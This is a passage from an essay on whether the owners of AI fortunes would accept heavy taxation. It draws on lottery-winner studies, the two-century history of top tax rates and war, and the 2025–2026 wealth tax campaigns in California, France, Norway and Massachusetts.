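The optimists' argument also depends on people eventually having enough. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness*, asked more than 4,000 millionaires how happy they were. Greater wealth was associated with greater happiness only above about $8 million to $10 million, and the differences were modest even there. Millionaires who had earned their money were somewhat happier than those who had inherited it.

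The researchers also asked people how much money they would need to be perfectly happy. Michael Norton, one of the researchers, told The Atlantic that people at every level of wealth tended to say two or three times as much as they had.

If people wanted only comfort, the extra money they say they want should shrink toward zero as they got richer. We would expect it to stay in proportion to their wealth if they compared themselves with others slightly richer than they are, but the logarithmic formula for wellbeing, in which every doubling of wealth adds the same amount, predicts this too. The question may also encourage people to name a figure. And people can want more money without being willing to fight a tax, which would slow the growth of a large fortune but rarely stop it.

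### The gap between lottery prizes and AI fortunes

All of this evidence comes from people with far less money than forecasters expect the owners of AI to have. The largest prize in the American lottery study was $15.1 million, and a fortune of $1 trillion is about 66,000 times as large. If the Swedish estimate is extended in a straight line, a prize of $1 billion would shift views on capital taxes by 440 standard deviations, on questions where the average left-wing and right-wing voters are one standard deviation apart. The effect must level off at some point, but we can't tell from the data where, or whether opposition then starts to fall.

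Lottery winners also differ from billionaires in that a prize could make them owe a wealth tax for the first time. Sweden's old wealth tax applied only above 1.5 million kronor, or roughly $218,000, so it is unsurprising that winners liked it less afterwards. A billionaire whose fortune grows a hundredfold already owed the tax, so the question is whether they mind paying the same share of much greater wealth. The Swedish study offers only weak evidence about people who were already well off. Of 35 comparisons between groups of winners, four were statistically significant, and three of those showed a stronger move to the right among winners whose incomes were already above average. With that many comparisons, one or two would probably look significant by chance.

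A lottery prize also leaves the rest of the country unchanged, so ending poverty costs as much as before, and the winner's contribution makes no visible difference. The optimists expect growth in total output to make an income floor cheap, but no experiment has put people in an economy that has grown that much. The nearest substitute is the historical record of how heavily several countries taxed their rich as they became many times richer over the past two centuries.

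## How taxes on the rich moved with growth and war since 1800

Over the past two centuries, top tax rates rose steeply only once, during about thirty years that included two world wars and a depression. From the 1970s they fell while output kept growing. If growth made elites easier to tax, top rates should instead have risen as countries got richer.

The American political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage (2015) compiled the fullest record of tax rates on the rich for their book *Taxing the Rich* (2016). The record covers income and inheritance taxes from 1800 to 2013 in 20 countries, mostly in Western Europe and North America. The book's first chapter, *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*, explains that they took most of the rates from the original laws. For six countries they could also work out what the rich actually paid, and the legal rate was a good guide to this, with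 some exceptions.

The years before 1914 are a fairly clean test of the claim that taxes on the rich rise with growth. Between 1820 and 1913, output per person more than doubled in Britain and roughly quadrupled in the United States, and many countries gave more men the vote. Yet no country in the record taxed top incomes at more than 10 percent or inheritances at more than 15 percent, according to Scheve in Stanford News Service's *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*. Including property taxes and annual wealth taxes doesn't change this overall pattern.

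Countries that raised mass armies for the First World War increased their top income tax rate from 4 percent in 1913 to 63 percent in 1920, according to Hemel's book review *Taxation as Compensation*. In countries that stayed out, the rate rose by only seven percentage points. Several of the countries that fought raised the rate above 70 percent, and some raised it above 90 percent in the Second World War.

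### Separating war from votes, inequality and growth

Mass armies, votes for all men and socialist parties arrived within a few decades of each other, so any of them could explain the rise in taxes. Scheve and Stasavage separated them by comparing countries that went through these changes at different times. They divided the record into five-year periods and estimated, for each country in each period:

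top rate = *a* × vote + *b* × war + *c* × left + *d* × output + country constant + period constant

The first three terms indicate whether all men could vote, whether the country had mobilised a mass army and whether a left-wing party led the government, and the fourth is output per person. All four are measured in the previous period, because a tax rise can't cause something that happened before it. The country constant accounts for lasting differences between countries, and the period constant accounts for anything that affected all of them at once. A second version replaces the country constant with the country's tax rate five years earlier.

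| What happened in the previous period | Change in top rate, allowing for lasting national differences | Change in top rate, allowing for the country's previous rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mass mobilisation for war | +18 points | +15 points |
| All men could vote | +2 points | −2 points |
| A left-wing party led the government | +2 points | +2 points |
| Output per person was higher | Zero or slightly negative | Zero or slightly negative |

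Only mobilisation had a large effect in both versions. The last row tests the outcome claim most directly, and it doesn't support the idea that countries that had grown richer than others went on to set higher top rates. The test would miss an effect of growth that all 20 countries shared, since the period constants absorb it. But shared growth didn't push top rates above 10 percent in the nineteenth century or keep them up after the 1970s.

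In 1900, countries where all men could vote had lower top income tax rates on average than countries where they couldn't. This surprised many readers, because the Meltzer and Richard model predicts that poorer voters will vote to tax the rich. British top rates also didn't rise soon after the voting reforms of 1832, 1867 or 1884. One possible explanation is that young democracies lacked the officials to collect an income tax, so Scheve and Stasavage repeated the test on inheritance tax, which is easier to collect, and found much the same. Hemel pointed out that they had left out women's suffrage, which other researchers have linked to redistribution.

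Wartime mobilisation seemed to raise the top tax rate more in democracies than elsewhere. In one version of the estimates, it raised the rate by about 24 percentage points in countries with competitive elections and by about 1 point elsewhere. In the other version, the gap was about 6 points and could have been due to chance.

Governments also didn't, on average, raise top tax rates when the share of income going to the very top rose. High top rates did tend to come before falls in inequality. Anyone who expects voters to tax the owners of AI simply because their fortunes have become enormous needs a reason to think AI will differ from past cases.

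### The argument that war made possible

Scheve and Stasavage thought the tax rises depended on what voters considered fair. Opponents of taxing the rich usually say that everyone should pay the same rate. Supporters usually say that the rich can better afford to pay, an argument based on diminishing marginal utility. Neither side wins decisively, and the top rate has usually been not much higher than everybody else's. Support for taxing the rich grows when people believe that the state has favoured them, because a higher tax then makes up for the favour. Scheve and Stasavage call this the compensatory argument.

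The world wars made the argument for taxing the rich very persuasive. Governments conscripted workers, while the owners of capital were often too old to fight and made money from war orders. David Lloyd George, the British Chancellor, made the argument gently in 1914, when the army still consisted of volunteers. He said that while millions risked their lives, those who couldn't volunteer were "not going to grudge a fair share of their possessions". After conscription began in 1916, the Labour Party demanded a "conscription of wealth" to match.

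Canada's Conservative government had paid for the First World War with tariffs, consumption taxes and debt, and its finance minister rejected an income tax as late as April 1917. The government announced conscription in May and introduced an income tax bill in July. In that autumn's election, the opposition complained that the government was conscripting "human life only", and the government's platform promised to conscript wealth through taxes.

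Everyone paid more during the wars, but the rich paid far more. The table shows the total tax that people with different incomes paid in Britain.

| Yearly income | 1913 | 1918 | 1937 | 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 5.4% | 9.9% | 10.4% | 19.1% |
| £1,000 | 5.2% | 16.9% | 11.8% | 32.2% |
| £10,000 | 8.0% | 42.5% | 39.1% | 68.3% |
| £50,000 | 8.4% | 50.6% | 56.7% | 90.7% |

Scheve and Stasavage also classified speeches about income tax in the British Parliament by their main argument. Compensatory arguments rose from less than 6 percent of the fairness arguments before the war to 62 percent during it.

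### Doubts about the explanation

Critics have mostly accepted the link between mobilisation and taxes but questioned the reason for it. The Cato Institute's review of *Taxing the Rich* found only two pieces of direct evidence for the compensatory argument: American polls from the Second World War, in which every class supported taxing the rich more, and the argument's wide support in the British Parliament and among American intellectuals during the First World War. The review also argued that Scheve and Stasavage had dismissed the simplest explanation, the need for money, merely because it couldn't account for everything. They had already responded to this objection by arguing that the countries in the worst financial trouble weren't the ones that taxed the rich most.

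Hemel questioned the fairness argument, because if young men are dying, fairness might require a sacrifice from everyone who stays at home, including people on ordinary incomes. He suggested instead that workers had a stronger bargaining position. Armies of that era needed huge numbers of young men, and the rich couldn't supply them, so the poor could demand more in return. On his account, the speeches about fairness may only have justified concessions that elites made because they needed soldiers.

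Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, tested the fairness explanation separately from the need for money. The British national debt rose from 30 percent of output in 1913 to 144 percent in 1918, and paying it off was a problem for the whole country, whereas the death rate varied widely from place to place. Tchaouchev used the records of 839,626 British war dead, found home addresses for about half of them, and estimated the share of each constituency's conscripts who had died. The median share was 6.3 percent, with a range from 1.3 percent in Southwark North to 26.5 percent in Sheffield Central.

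For each extra percentage point of conscripts killed, left-wing parties gained about half a percentage point of the vote between 1918 and 1935. Across 424 parliamentary votes, Members of Parliament from the worst-hit places were also more likely to support progressive taxes, and the effect was strongest among Conservatives, who normally opposed them. Industrial towns may have both voted Labour and sent less healthy men to the front, so Tchaouchev controlled for their occupations and their 1910 vote. The result is good evidence that wartime deaths changed how people voted and that voters influenced politicians. Tchaouchev acknowledged that debt probably mattered as well.

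War raised taxes on the rich more in some countries than in others. *War mobilization or war destruction?* (Haffert 2019) found that countries whose factories and buildings had been severely damaged raised these taxes much less, because their governments worried about who would pay for rebuilding. *War, inequality, and taxation* (Dorr and Shin 2020) found that mass warfare led to higher taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent them. Both findings suggest that the rich still resisted taxes in wartime, and that they were more successful when they had the money to resist or when the country needed their capital.

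### Britain from 1909 to 1920

The histories of four countries show in more detail who resisted taxes on the rich and what overcame that resistance. Britain's is evidence against the view that only war can raise these taxes. In 1909 Lloyd George needed money for battleships and for the old-age pensions that Parliament had approved the year before. His "People's Budget" included an extra tax on incomes above £5,000, higher taxes on inheritance and new taxes on land. A review in Prospect criticised Scheve and Stasavage for understating the budget's importance, since it raised the tax rate on the richest from 5 to 8 percent in peacetime and followed large increases in inheritance tax in 1907.

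The House of Lords, where the great landowners sat, rejected the budget by 350 votes to 75. By convention the Lords didn't block the government's finances, so the Liberal government called an election. The Liberals lost their majority in January 1910 but stayed in office with Irish and Labour support, and the Lords let the budget through. The government then decided to end the Lords' veto over taxes. After another election that December, ministers revealed that the king had agreed to create hundreds of new Liberal peers if the Lords refused to give it up. In August 1911 they passed the Parliament Act, which ended it, by 131 votes to 114.

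The tax passed mainly because of elections, without a war or a revolt. But the peers finally gave way because the government threatened to create hundreds more of them, which would have made their own titles less valuable. The tax was small, with a top rate of 8.33 percent on the eve of the First World War.

By 1918 it was 43.33 percent, and in 1920 a coalition government with a Conservative Chancellor, Austen Chamberlain, raised it to 60 percent. The number of workers on strike each year had risen from 300,000 in 1914 to 2 million in 1919, all men now had the vote, and Labour was calling for a capital levy, a one-off tax on wealth. Tchaouchev quotes Chamberlain as saying that if Conservative members who objected to his tax on excess profits refused his proposals, "they will get them and a Capital Levy from someone else". Amodei made nearly the same argument in 2026 when he warned billionaires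 about a worse tax designed by a mob.

### Bismarck's insurance laws

Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, wanted to weaken the workers' movement. In 1878 he persuaded parliament to ban socialist organisations and meetings. Over the next decade he introduced compulsory insurance against sickness (1883), accidents (1884), and old age and disability (1889). He hoped that workers who depended on the state for their security would stay loyal to it.

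Bismarck wanted the state to pay a large part of the cost of workers' accident insurance. Liberals objected to making insurance compulsory and to the subsidy, and many in the Catholic Centre Party feared a stronger central government. The first accident bill failed in 1881 after the Reichstag removed the subsidy. Some owners of heavy industry were more supportive, because they expected insurance to replace unpredictable lawsuits from injured workers with a regular premium.

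The insurance laws passed once the plan was for workers and employers to pay most of the cost. Workers paid two-thirds of the sickness contributions and employers one-third. Employers paid for accident insurance. Workers and employers split the cost of pensions, which began at age 70, and the state added a small supplement. Prussia, the largest German state, reformed its income tax in 1891, with a top rate of 4 percent.

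Acemoglu and Robinson used Germany as their example of an elite that redistributes to keep power, and the timing fits their argument well. But Bismarck's social insurance cost the elite little, since much of the money came from workers' own wages. It also failed to win the loyalty Bismarck wanted. The socialists won about 440,000 votes in 1878 and 1.4 million in 1890, when the ban on their organizations lapsed and Bismarck lost office.

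### The United States

The American income tax of 1913 took little from the rich and nothing from everyone else. Its 7 percent top rate applied only to income above $500,000, or close to $9 million in 2002 dollars, according to Carasso and Steuerle's *A Brief History of the Top Tax Rate*. The figures below come from FRED's *U.S Individual Income Tax* series, which runs to 2018. The top rate was still 37 percent in 2026, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Historical income tax rates*.

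| Year | Top rate | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 7% | New tax, peace |
| 1918 | 77% | First World War |
| 1925 | 25% | Peace and rapid growth |
| 1932 | 63% | Great Depression |
| 1944 | 94% | Second World War |
| 1963 | 91% | Long boom |
| 1965 | 70% | Long boom |
| 1988 | 28% | Peace and growth |
| 2018 | 37% | Peace and growth |

The top US tax rate has not risen in step with growth, even though it is now about five times as high as in 1913 and output per person is more than five times as high. The rate's yearly increases from 1913 to 2018 add up to about 176 percentage points. About 102 of those points came during or just before American wars, including Korea and Vietnam, 54 came in the Depression of the 1930s, and about 20 came in all the other years combined.

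The rich were already avoiding the tax in the 1920s, as Winters described, and they had help in bringing the top rate down again. Isaac Martin's history of their campaigns, reviewed in *Tearing Out the Income Tax by the (Grass)Roots* (Zelenak 2014), describes "tax clubs" run by rural bankers, who weren't rich enough to pay the top rate. The bankers competed for investors with federal land banks, which could offer tax-free interest. At a top rate of 46 percent, a rich investor kept 2.7 percent from a taxable bond that paid 5 percent. At 25 percent the investor kept 3.75 percent, so the rural banks could compete more easily. The clubs helped to win the cut to 25 percent.

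The tax increases of the 1930s are the largest exception to the war theory, and they fit the abundance theory even less well, because the United States had become much poorer. Congress raised the top rate to 63 percent in 1932 to reduce the deficit. In 1935 Franklin Roosevelt won a rate of 79 percent on the largest incomes. Senator Huey Long claimed millions of followers for a plan to cap private fortunes, and Roosevelt wanted to win some of them back.

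The Second World War extended the federal income tax from the rich to most workers. The share of workers who paid it rose from 7 percent in 1939 to 66 percent in 1944. The rich kept fighting the top rate after the war. Their allies had begun a campaign in the late 1930s for a constitutional amendment to limit income tax to 25 percent, and by the end of 1951 they needed only six more states to call a convention. The campaign then faded, partly because people feared what else a convention might change. Congress cut the top rate in 1964, 1981 and 1986, and the 1986 law closed many tax shelters in return.

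### Sweden's bargain and its end

Sweden fought in neither world war and still became one of the highest-taxing countries in the world. The Social Democrats led its government almost without a break from 1932 to 1976. In 1938 the main employers' and union federations signed an agreement at Saltsjöbaden in which the employers accepted strong unions and the unions accepted that owners would run their firms.

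The tax system matched the bargain. It taxed high personal incomes heavily, with a top rate above 80 percent by the late 1970s, including local taxes, but taxed reinvested company profits much more lightly. Families such as the Wallenbergs could also control large firms through shares with extra votes. Owners gave up much of what they might have spent on themselves but kept control of their companies, a trade that people who care more about control than comfort should be willing to make.

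The unions then asked for control of the firms too. In 1976 their federation adopted a plan by the economist Rudolf Meidner, under which large firms would issue new shares worth 20 percent of their yearly profits to funds run for employees. For a firm worth 20 times its profits, that is 1 percent of its value a year, less than half of what Altman's American Equity Fund would take. Business owners who had lived with very high income taxes for decades organised a large campaign against the funds, and in October 1983 tens of thousands marched in Stockholm. Parliament passed a much weaker version, which a centre-right government abolished after 1991.

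Sweden cut its top income tax rates sharply in the reform of 1990–91. A Social Democratic government abolished the inheritance tax in 2004, and its centre-right successor abolished the wealth tax in 2007. By then Swedes were more than four times as rich as they had been in 1938.

Scheve and Stasavage's opening chapter cites the Swedish repeal and Canada's in 1971 as evidence against the idea that the rich get their way by buying political influence, because private money played a much smaller part in elections in both countries than in the United States. But the rich can also move abroad or hide their money. Ingvar Kamprad, the founder of IKEA, left in 1973. Careful planning can also avoid much of an inheritance tax. WEALTHPOL's *The rise and fall of inheritance taxation in advanced democracies* quotes Roy Jenkins, a former British Chancellor, who called it "a voluntary levy" on people who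 trusted their heirs even less than the tax office. An inheritance tax soon loses public support when the richest families escape it and ordinary heirs pay.

Moving money abroad can't be the whole explanation. Genschel and colleagues, who studied inheritance tax in 87 countries, pointed out that money could also cross borders easily in the nineteenth century, when inequality was high.

### High rates during the long boom

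From 1945 to about 1975, incomes in rich countries grew faster than ever before, and top tax rates stayed very high. In the United States, the top rate was 91 percent or more from 1951 to 1963. Viewed alone, this period looks like the best evidence that growth makes the rich comfortable enough to accept high taxes.

But governments had set those rates in wartime, and keeping a tax is easier than introducing one, because its opponents need a majority to repeal it. The economist Juliana Londoño Vélez found that mass mobilisation continued to affect top rates after the fighting ended (abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution, *Does war drive progressive income taxation?*, 2015). The American campaign to limit the tax to 25 percent was also at its strongest during the boom, so the rich had not come to accept it.

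The rates were also less of a burden than they appear. In 1958 only 0.3 percent of American tax returns faced a rate above 50 percent, according to Zelenak. The few people subject to the top rates could often rearrange their income to avoid them.

Hemel thought that the compensatory argument also fit this period poorly. Many of the middle-aged men who paid those rates in the 1960s had fought in the Second World War, so the tax was a second sacrifice for them. And the American rate fell to 70 percent just as the deployment to Vietnam was growing. Habit and the need to pay off war debts may explain the high rates better, though nobody has tested this thoroughly.

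Growth didn't keep top tax rates high for long. The first large American cut came in 1964, in the middle of the boom. The cuts of the 1980s followed a decade of slower growth, which fits Friedman's theory that people become less generous when their living standards stall. But Scheve and Stasavage found no sign across their 20 countries that governments had on average cut top rates because growth slowed. They think the argument about wartime sacrifice lost force as the wars receded, leaving supporters of high taxes with vaguer appeals to fairness.

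Scheve and Stasavage do not expect taxes on the rich to return to their old rates. They argue that railways made mass armies possible, but precise missiles and drones have made them unnecessary, so governments no longer need to ask whole populations to sacrifice for war.

### Scheidel's four levellers

Walter Scheidel, a historian at Stanford, made a much broader claim about violence in *The Great Leveler* (2017). He argued that four forces have done most to reduce inequality over thousands of years: mass warfare, revolution, the collapse of states and pandemics. Revolutionaries seize property. When a state collapses, everyone suffers, but the rich have more to lose. The Black Death killed so many workers in medieval Europe that the survivors could demand higher wages. Scheidel also looked for peaceful causes, such as land reform, and found few that had a large effect. *Review of Walter Scheidel's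 The Great Leveler* (2019) summed up his thesis as "violence and only violence significantly reduces inequality".

Iacono (2018), reviewing the book for the London School of Economics, valued it but hoped that scholars would look harder for cases of peaceful levelling. Sweden is an obvious candidate, since it became one of the world's most equal countries without fighting. Scheidel argues that the war affected Sweden too, because the country armed heavily and its citizens accepted taxes and controls that they would have refused in safer times. Hemel noted that neutral countries also raised their tax rates dramatically during the Second World War. But Sweden kept becoming more equal for decades after 1945, which makes it doubtful that the war remained the main cause.

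Even if Scheidel is right, his thesis only partly answers the optimists. He was explaining inequality, and many optimists would accept any amount of inequality as long as everybody has enough. His cases also provide little evidence of what an elite will agree to, because a plague or a collapsing state makes the rich poorer whether or not they consent.

History may also be a weak guide to something that has never happened. Hemel imagined someone studying the same question at the start of the twentieth century. That person could have concluded from the record that democracies would never tax the rich heavily, and would have been wrong within twenty years. Very rapid growth from AI would be at least as new as the world wars were in 1914. This is a fair reason to doubt predictions that the rich will be generous and, equally, predictions that they will resist.

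### Richer countries do spend more on social protection

The outcome claim has more support in what governments spend than in whom they tax. The economic historian Peter Lindert showed in *Growing Public* (2004) that social spending has risen greatly as countries have grown richer. In 1900 even the most generous governments spent less than 2 percent of national output on pensions, health, unemployment and poor relief. Members of the OECD, most of which are rich countries, now spend about 21 percent on average. Lindert attributed the rise to higher incomes, ageing populations and wider voting rights. This rise is the best historical evidence for the abundance view, and it is what Wagner's law would predict.

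Most of the growth in tax revenue didn't come from the rich. In the countries Scheve and Stasavage studied, tax revenue grew on average from 9 percent of output in 1900 to 20 percent in 1950 and 43 percent by the end of the century. Much of the increase after 1950 came while top rates were falling. The money came from income taxes on ordinary workers, contributions deducted from wages and taxes on spending. The American income tax covered 0.8 percent of the population in 1913 and 89 percent in 1948, according to the Internal Revenue Service. Sweden taxes most purchases at 25 percent.

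Lindert thought this breadth was one reason large welfare states hadn't damaged growth as much as critics expected, since they taxed capital fairly lightly. It also made them popular, because most of the people who paid could expect a pension or medical care in return. He noticed that countries with the widest gap between rich and poor tended to redistribute the least from rich to poor, and called this the Robin Hood paradox.

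Growth has made societies much more willing to protect their members, but most people have paid for that protection out of their own wages. The rich had to agree to far less than the size of the welfare state suggests. If AI shrinks the wages that now pay for social protection, governments will have to raise sums from the owners of capital that they have seldom raised in peacetime.

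## How the wealthy met new tax proposals in 2025 and 2026

In November 2026 Californians voted on Proposition 40, a peacetime proposal to raise a very large sum from the owners of capital. It would have charged every resident worth more than $1 billion a one-time tax of 5 percent of their net worth. The union behind it, SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, wanted to replace federal health care funding that the state was about to lose. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 40* (2026), 90 percent of the money would have had to go to health care, and the tax would have excluded most real estate, pensions and retirement accounts. It would have applied to any billionaire who lived in California on January 1, 2026, even if they moved away during the campaign.

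The union expected the tax to raise $100 billion. The California Budget & Policy Center counted about 250 billionaires in the state with $2 trillion between them, so a 5 percent tax would raise that much if none of them found a way to pay less. The Legislative Analyst's Office, a nonpartisan body that advises the state legislature, expected only "tens of billions", partly because billionaires would try to reduce their tax and partly because share prices move.

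California voters rejected the proposed wealth tax by 52.8 to 47.2 percent, according to Hwang (2026) in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*.

### What the campaign cost and what it saved

Wealthy opponents gave $378.4 million to oppose the tax, including money for two rival ballot measures, Propositions 41 and 42. Supporters raised $33.5 million. Google co-founder Sergey Brin, the largest donor, gave about $102 million to a committee he had set up in January (Hong, 2026, *Silicon Valley's richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one*). Fortune estimated that Brin would have owed about $13 billion if the tax had passed.

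The table shows how far the campaign had to lower the tax's chances of passing to pay for itself.

| Who pays for the campaign | Cost | Tax at stake | Drop in the tax's chances needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the donors, if the tax would have raised $100 billion | $378.4 million | $100 billion | 0.4 percentage points |
| All the donors, if it would have raised $30 billion | $378.4 million | $30 billion | 1.3 points |
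| Brin, paying what he actually gave | $102 million | $13 billion | 0.8 points |
| Brin, if he had paid for everything | $378.4 million | $13 billion | 2.9 points |

Brin could have paid for the whole campaign alone and expected to profit if it made the tax at least 3 percentage points less likely. This fits Winters's account of wealth defence.

The tax would barely have changed how its payers live. Gabriel Zucman, a French economist who campaigns for taxes on billionaires, estimates that their wealth grows by an average of 6 percent a year, according to a review of his book that the University of Technology Sydney published. A 5 percent tax would have taken less than an average year's growth. But the campaign also cost them little, so the size of their donations doesn't show how much they minded the tax.

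Some billionaires also prepared to leave the state. Fortune reported that the investors Peter Thiel and David Sacks and both founders of Google had taken steps to move by February. Leaving could not exempt anyone who was still a resident on January 1 from this tax, but it could protect them from later ones and from the state's ordinary income tax.

### The ban on future wealth taxes

Proposition 42 offered a cheaper way to avoid future taxes than moving out of state. It amends the state constitution to forbid new state taxes on owning personal property, including shares, business interests, intellectual property and retirement accounts. It does not affect real estate taxes or existing income taxes. The amendment also forbids retroactive state taxes except in a declared emergency, according to The Jerusalem Post's *California voters pass ban on new personal property taxes*. Its backers wrote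 it to override Proposition 40 if both passed, because the measure with more votes would generally have prevailed.

The ban's share of the vote fell from 54 percent the day after the election to 51.6 percent on November 9 as counties counted later ballots. On November 13 the Associated Press said the ban was set to pass, with a lead of 2.6 points and about 96 percent of the votes counted. Opponents would have had to win roughly four-fifths of the remaining ballots to defeat it. The certified figures were not due until December 11, according to the California Secretary of State's *Election Results* (2026), so the final margin may differ slightly.

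Billionaires supplied most of the $159 million behind Proposition 42, but firefighters' and police unions promoted it, as Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026) reported in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*. Advertisements presented the measure as protection for pensions and retirement savings.

Proposition 42's ban weakens the defence that the billionaires objected to a badly written tax rather than to paying more, because it also rules out a well-written one. Proposition 40 did give them plenty to object to. CalTax, a taxpayers' group that opposed the measure, warned in a paper that owners would have had little time to value assets that had never been traded, perhaps before the state had issued any rules for doing so. Several Democratic leaders had said they wanted the rich to pay more but disliked Proposition 40's design. They can no longer propose a better version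 at state level unless voters first change the constitution again.

Under Altman's 2021 plan, owners would have accepted a yearly tax in exchange for a constitutional limit on it. California's billionaires got such a limit without paying a new tax.

### Did the billionaires buy the result?

In the Meltzer and Richard model, almost everyone should want to tax 250 people and spend the money on health care. A majority voted against it, and the campaign is an obvious explanation. Money could have decided the result, since the tax would have passed if 3 voters in every 100 had switched sides. The rival measures also helped defeat the tax. *California Voters Pass Ban on Wealth Taxes* (Kiernan, 2026) reports that they forced the union to spend most of its available money early in the year on gathering signatures. The union then had little left to answer advertisements, texts and mailers claiming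 that the tax was a step towards taxing ordinary people's retirement accounts.

About 7 in 10 voters aged 65 or over, who would have worried most about those accounts, said they voted no, while most voters under 30 said they voted yes, according to the poll in ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026). Only about half of voters with household incomes below $100,000 supported the tax. The poll can't show whether the advertisements changed anyone's mind, because older people may have disliked the tax from the start.

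The donors did not get everything they wanted. Voters rejected Proposition 41, the second rival measure, and passed Proposition 3, which makes permanent a tax on incomes above $371,000 that would have expired in 2031. The tax raises $5 billion to $15 billion a year, according to the California Secretary of State's *Prop 3*. Hwang, Yu and Kuang (2026) concluded in *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* that Californians want to tax the rich only sometimes.

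The two taxes affect billionaires very differently because shareholders owe no income tax on gains until they sell. Zucman calculated that California's billionaires pay only 0.07 percent of their wealth each year in state income tax, as quoted in Common Dreams' *'Thinking He Can Fool Everyone,' Newsom Backs One Billionaires Tax*. At that rate, Proposition 40 would have taken about 70 years of state income tax at once. Proposition 3 falls mostly on well-paid professionals and people who sell assets, and it raises nobody's current rate.

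The California Teachers Association, the state's largest teachers' union, also opposed the tax. Along with Governor Gavin Newsom, it argued that a one-time tax would not solve the state's lasting budget problems. The union had a further interest in school funding. California's constitution reserves part of the state's revenue for schools, but that rule would not have applied to the new money, and the union was backing Proposition 3, which would pay for schools every year. Planned Parenthood and the California Medical Association opposed the tax too, although nearly all the money would have gone to health care.

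Newsom had also fought a tax on the rich in 2022, when Proposition 30 would have raised taxes on incomes above $2 million, mainly to pay for electric cars. Its supporters, financed mostly by the ride-hailing company Lyft, had more money than its opponents. Lookout reported that support fell in the polls after Newsom appeared in an advertisement against the measure, and it lost. A campaigner for it told KQED that Newsom's role had "100%" contributed to the defeat. The result suggests that a popular Democratic governor can defeat a tax on the rich in California even when its opponents have less money.

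Newsom's main argument in 2026 was that the rich would leave. In *It's time for a national billionaires' tax and a new social compact*, he wrote that wealth "shops for the state with the lowest taxes". California depends heavily on income tax from its richest residents, so a governor who wants to protect schools and health care has reason to fear their departure. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected the state to lose less than $1 billion a year, while the CalTax paper cited an estimate of $3.53 billion to $4.49 billion. If the tax had raised $40 billion, a loss of less than $1 billion a year would have taken more than 40 years to cancel that gain, and a loss of $4 billion a year would have taken ten.

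The higher estimate is hard to reconcile with Zucman's. If billionaires pay 0.07 percent of $2 trillion, their state income tax totals about $1.4 billion, and their departure alone can't cost the state more than that. Either Zucman's figure is too low or the higher estimate includes losses from companies and other taxpayers leaving with them. Zucman supports wealth taxes and CalTax opposes them, so neither is neutral.

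Whichever figure is right, the fear that the rich will leave gives them influence without their having to spend anything. Newsom could sincerely oppose the tax for the schools' sake, and his reason would still be that billionaires were unwilling to pay it. The donations explain only part of the result, but most of the rest is also due to resistance by the rich.

Newsom proposed a national tax instead, because billionaires find it harder to leave the United States than California. He gave no rate and didn't explain how the tax would work, according to *Newsom Floats Federal Wealth Tax After California Deal Fails* (Clanton and Carson, 2026). He described it as a minimum tax that would make billionaires pay at least the rate their own workers pay. If it applied to income, as an earlier federal proposal of this kind did, it could miss most of the growth in their fortunes. It is hard to tell whether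 Newsom meant the plan seriously, since a governor cannot enact a federal tax.

### France, Norway and Massachusetts

France came closer to adopting a national tax of this kind. Zucman proposed that anyone worth more than €100 million pay at least 2 percent of their wealth in tax each year, including the taxes they already pay. It would have affected about 1,800 households, and he expected it to raise around €20 billion a year, although other economists expected far less. Zucman argued that the French system is roughly progressive except at the very top. According to the UTS review, most people pay around half their income in taxes of all kinds, but the ultra-rich pay about 13 percent.

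The National Assembly passed the tax by 116 votes to 39 in February 2025, with most deputies absent. The Senate, where the right has a majority, rejected it in June. The Assembly voted it down in October by 228 to 172, although polls that autumn found that a large majority of the public supported it. Bernard Arnault, the richest person in France, called Zucman a "far-left activist". France was in a deep budget crisis, but according to Scheve and Stasavage's history, such a crisis is seldom enough by itself to make a government tax the rich heavily.

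Norway already has a wealth tax, and when a centre-left government raised the top rate to 1.1 percent a year in 2022, the wealthy responded mainly by leaving. The newspaper Dagens Næringsliv counted more than 30 very rich people who moved abroad that year, more than in the previous 13 years combined. Kjell Inge Røkke, one of the richest, went to Switzerland, which also has a wealth tax but a milder one for many newcomers. The government then tightened its exit tax, which charges people who leave on gains they have not yet cashed in. The wealth tax still raises roughly 30 billion kroner (about $3 billion) a year, and Labour stayed in power after the September 2025 election, in which the tax was a leading issue. Newsom's warning was partly right about what the rich do, but a national government can make leaving expensive far more easily than California can.

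In 2022, Massachusetts voters approved an additional 4 percent tax on income above $1 million to fund education and transport, by about 52 percent to 48 percent. The state had budgeted for $1 billion in the first full fiscal year but collected more than $2 billion, then close to $3 billion the year after. Voters had rejected five earlier proposals for graduated income taxes, so a defeat like California's need not be final. The union behind Proposition 40 has said it will try again in 2028 if the legislature does not find the money for health care.

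| Place | Tax | Decision | What the rich did |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2026 | 5% of wealth above $1 billion, once | Voters rejected it, 52.8% to 47.2% | Spent $378.4 million on the campaign, and some prepared to leave |
| France, 2025 | At least 2% a year on wealth above €100 million | Assembly rejected it, 228 to 172 | Campaigned against it in public |
| Norway, 2022 | Top wealth tax rate raised to 1.1% | Still in force | More than 30 of the very rich left in a year |
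| Massachusetts, 2022 | Extra 4% on income above $1 million | Voters approved it, about 52% to 48% | Some paid for a campaign and were outspent |

Massachusetts differs from California in several ways, so it's hard to say which one mattered. Teachers' unions opposed California's tax but supported the one in Massachusetts, where they had enough money to outspend the opponents by about two to one. The Massachusetts tax was also on income, which costs a billionaire with unsold shares much less than a tax on wealth would. That may be why nobody spent hundreds of millions of dollars to stop it.

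### Billionaires who accepted a tax

A few billionaires accepted or supported California's proposal. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told Bloomberg Television in January 2026 that he was "perfectly fine" with whatever tax the state chose to apply. His fortune was then around $160 billion, so the tax would have come to roughly $8 billion. Tom Steyer, a former hedge fund manager who ran for governor, endorsed the tax and called himself "the billionaire who wants to tax other billionaires", according to Axios. He later said it didn't go far enough. Neither candidate who reached the November ballot for governor supported it.

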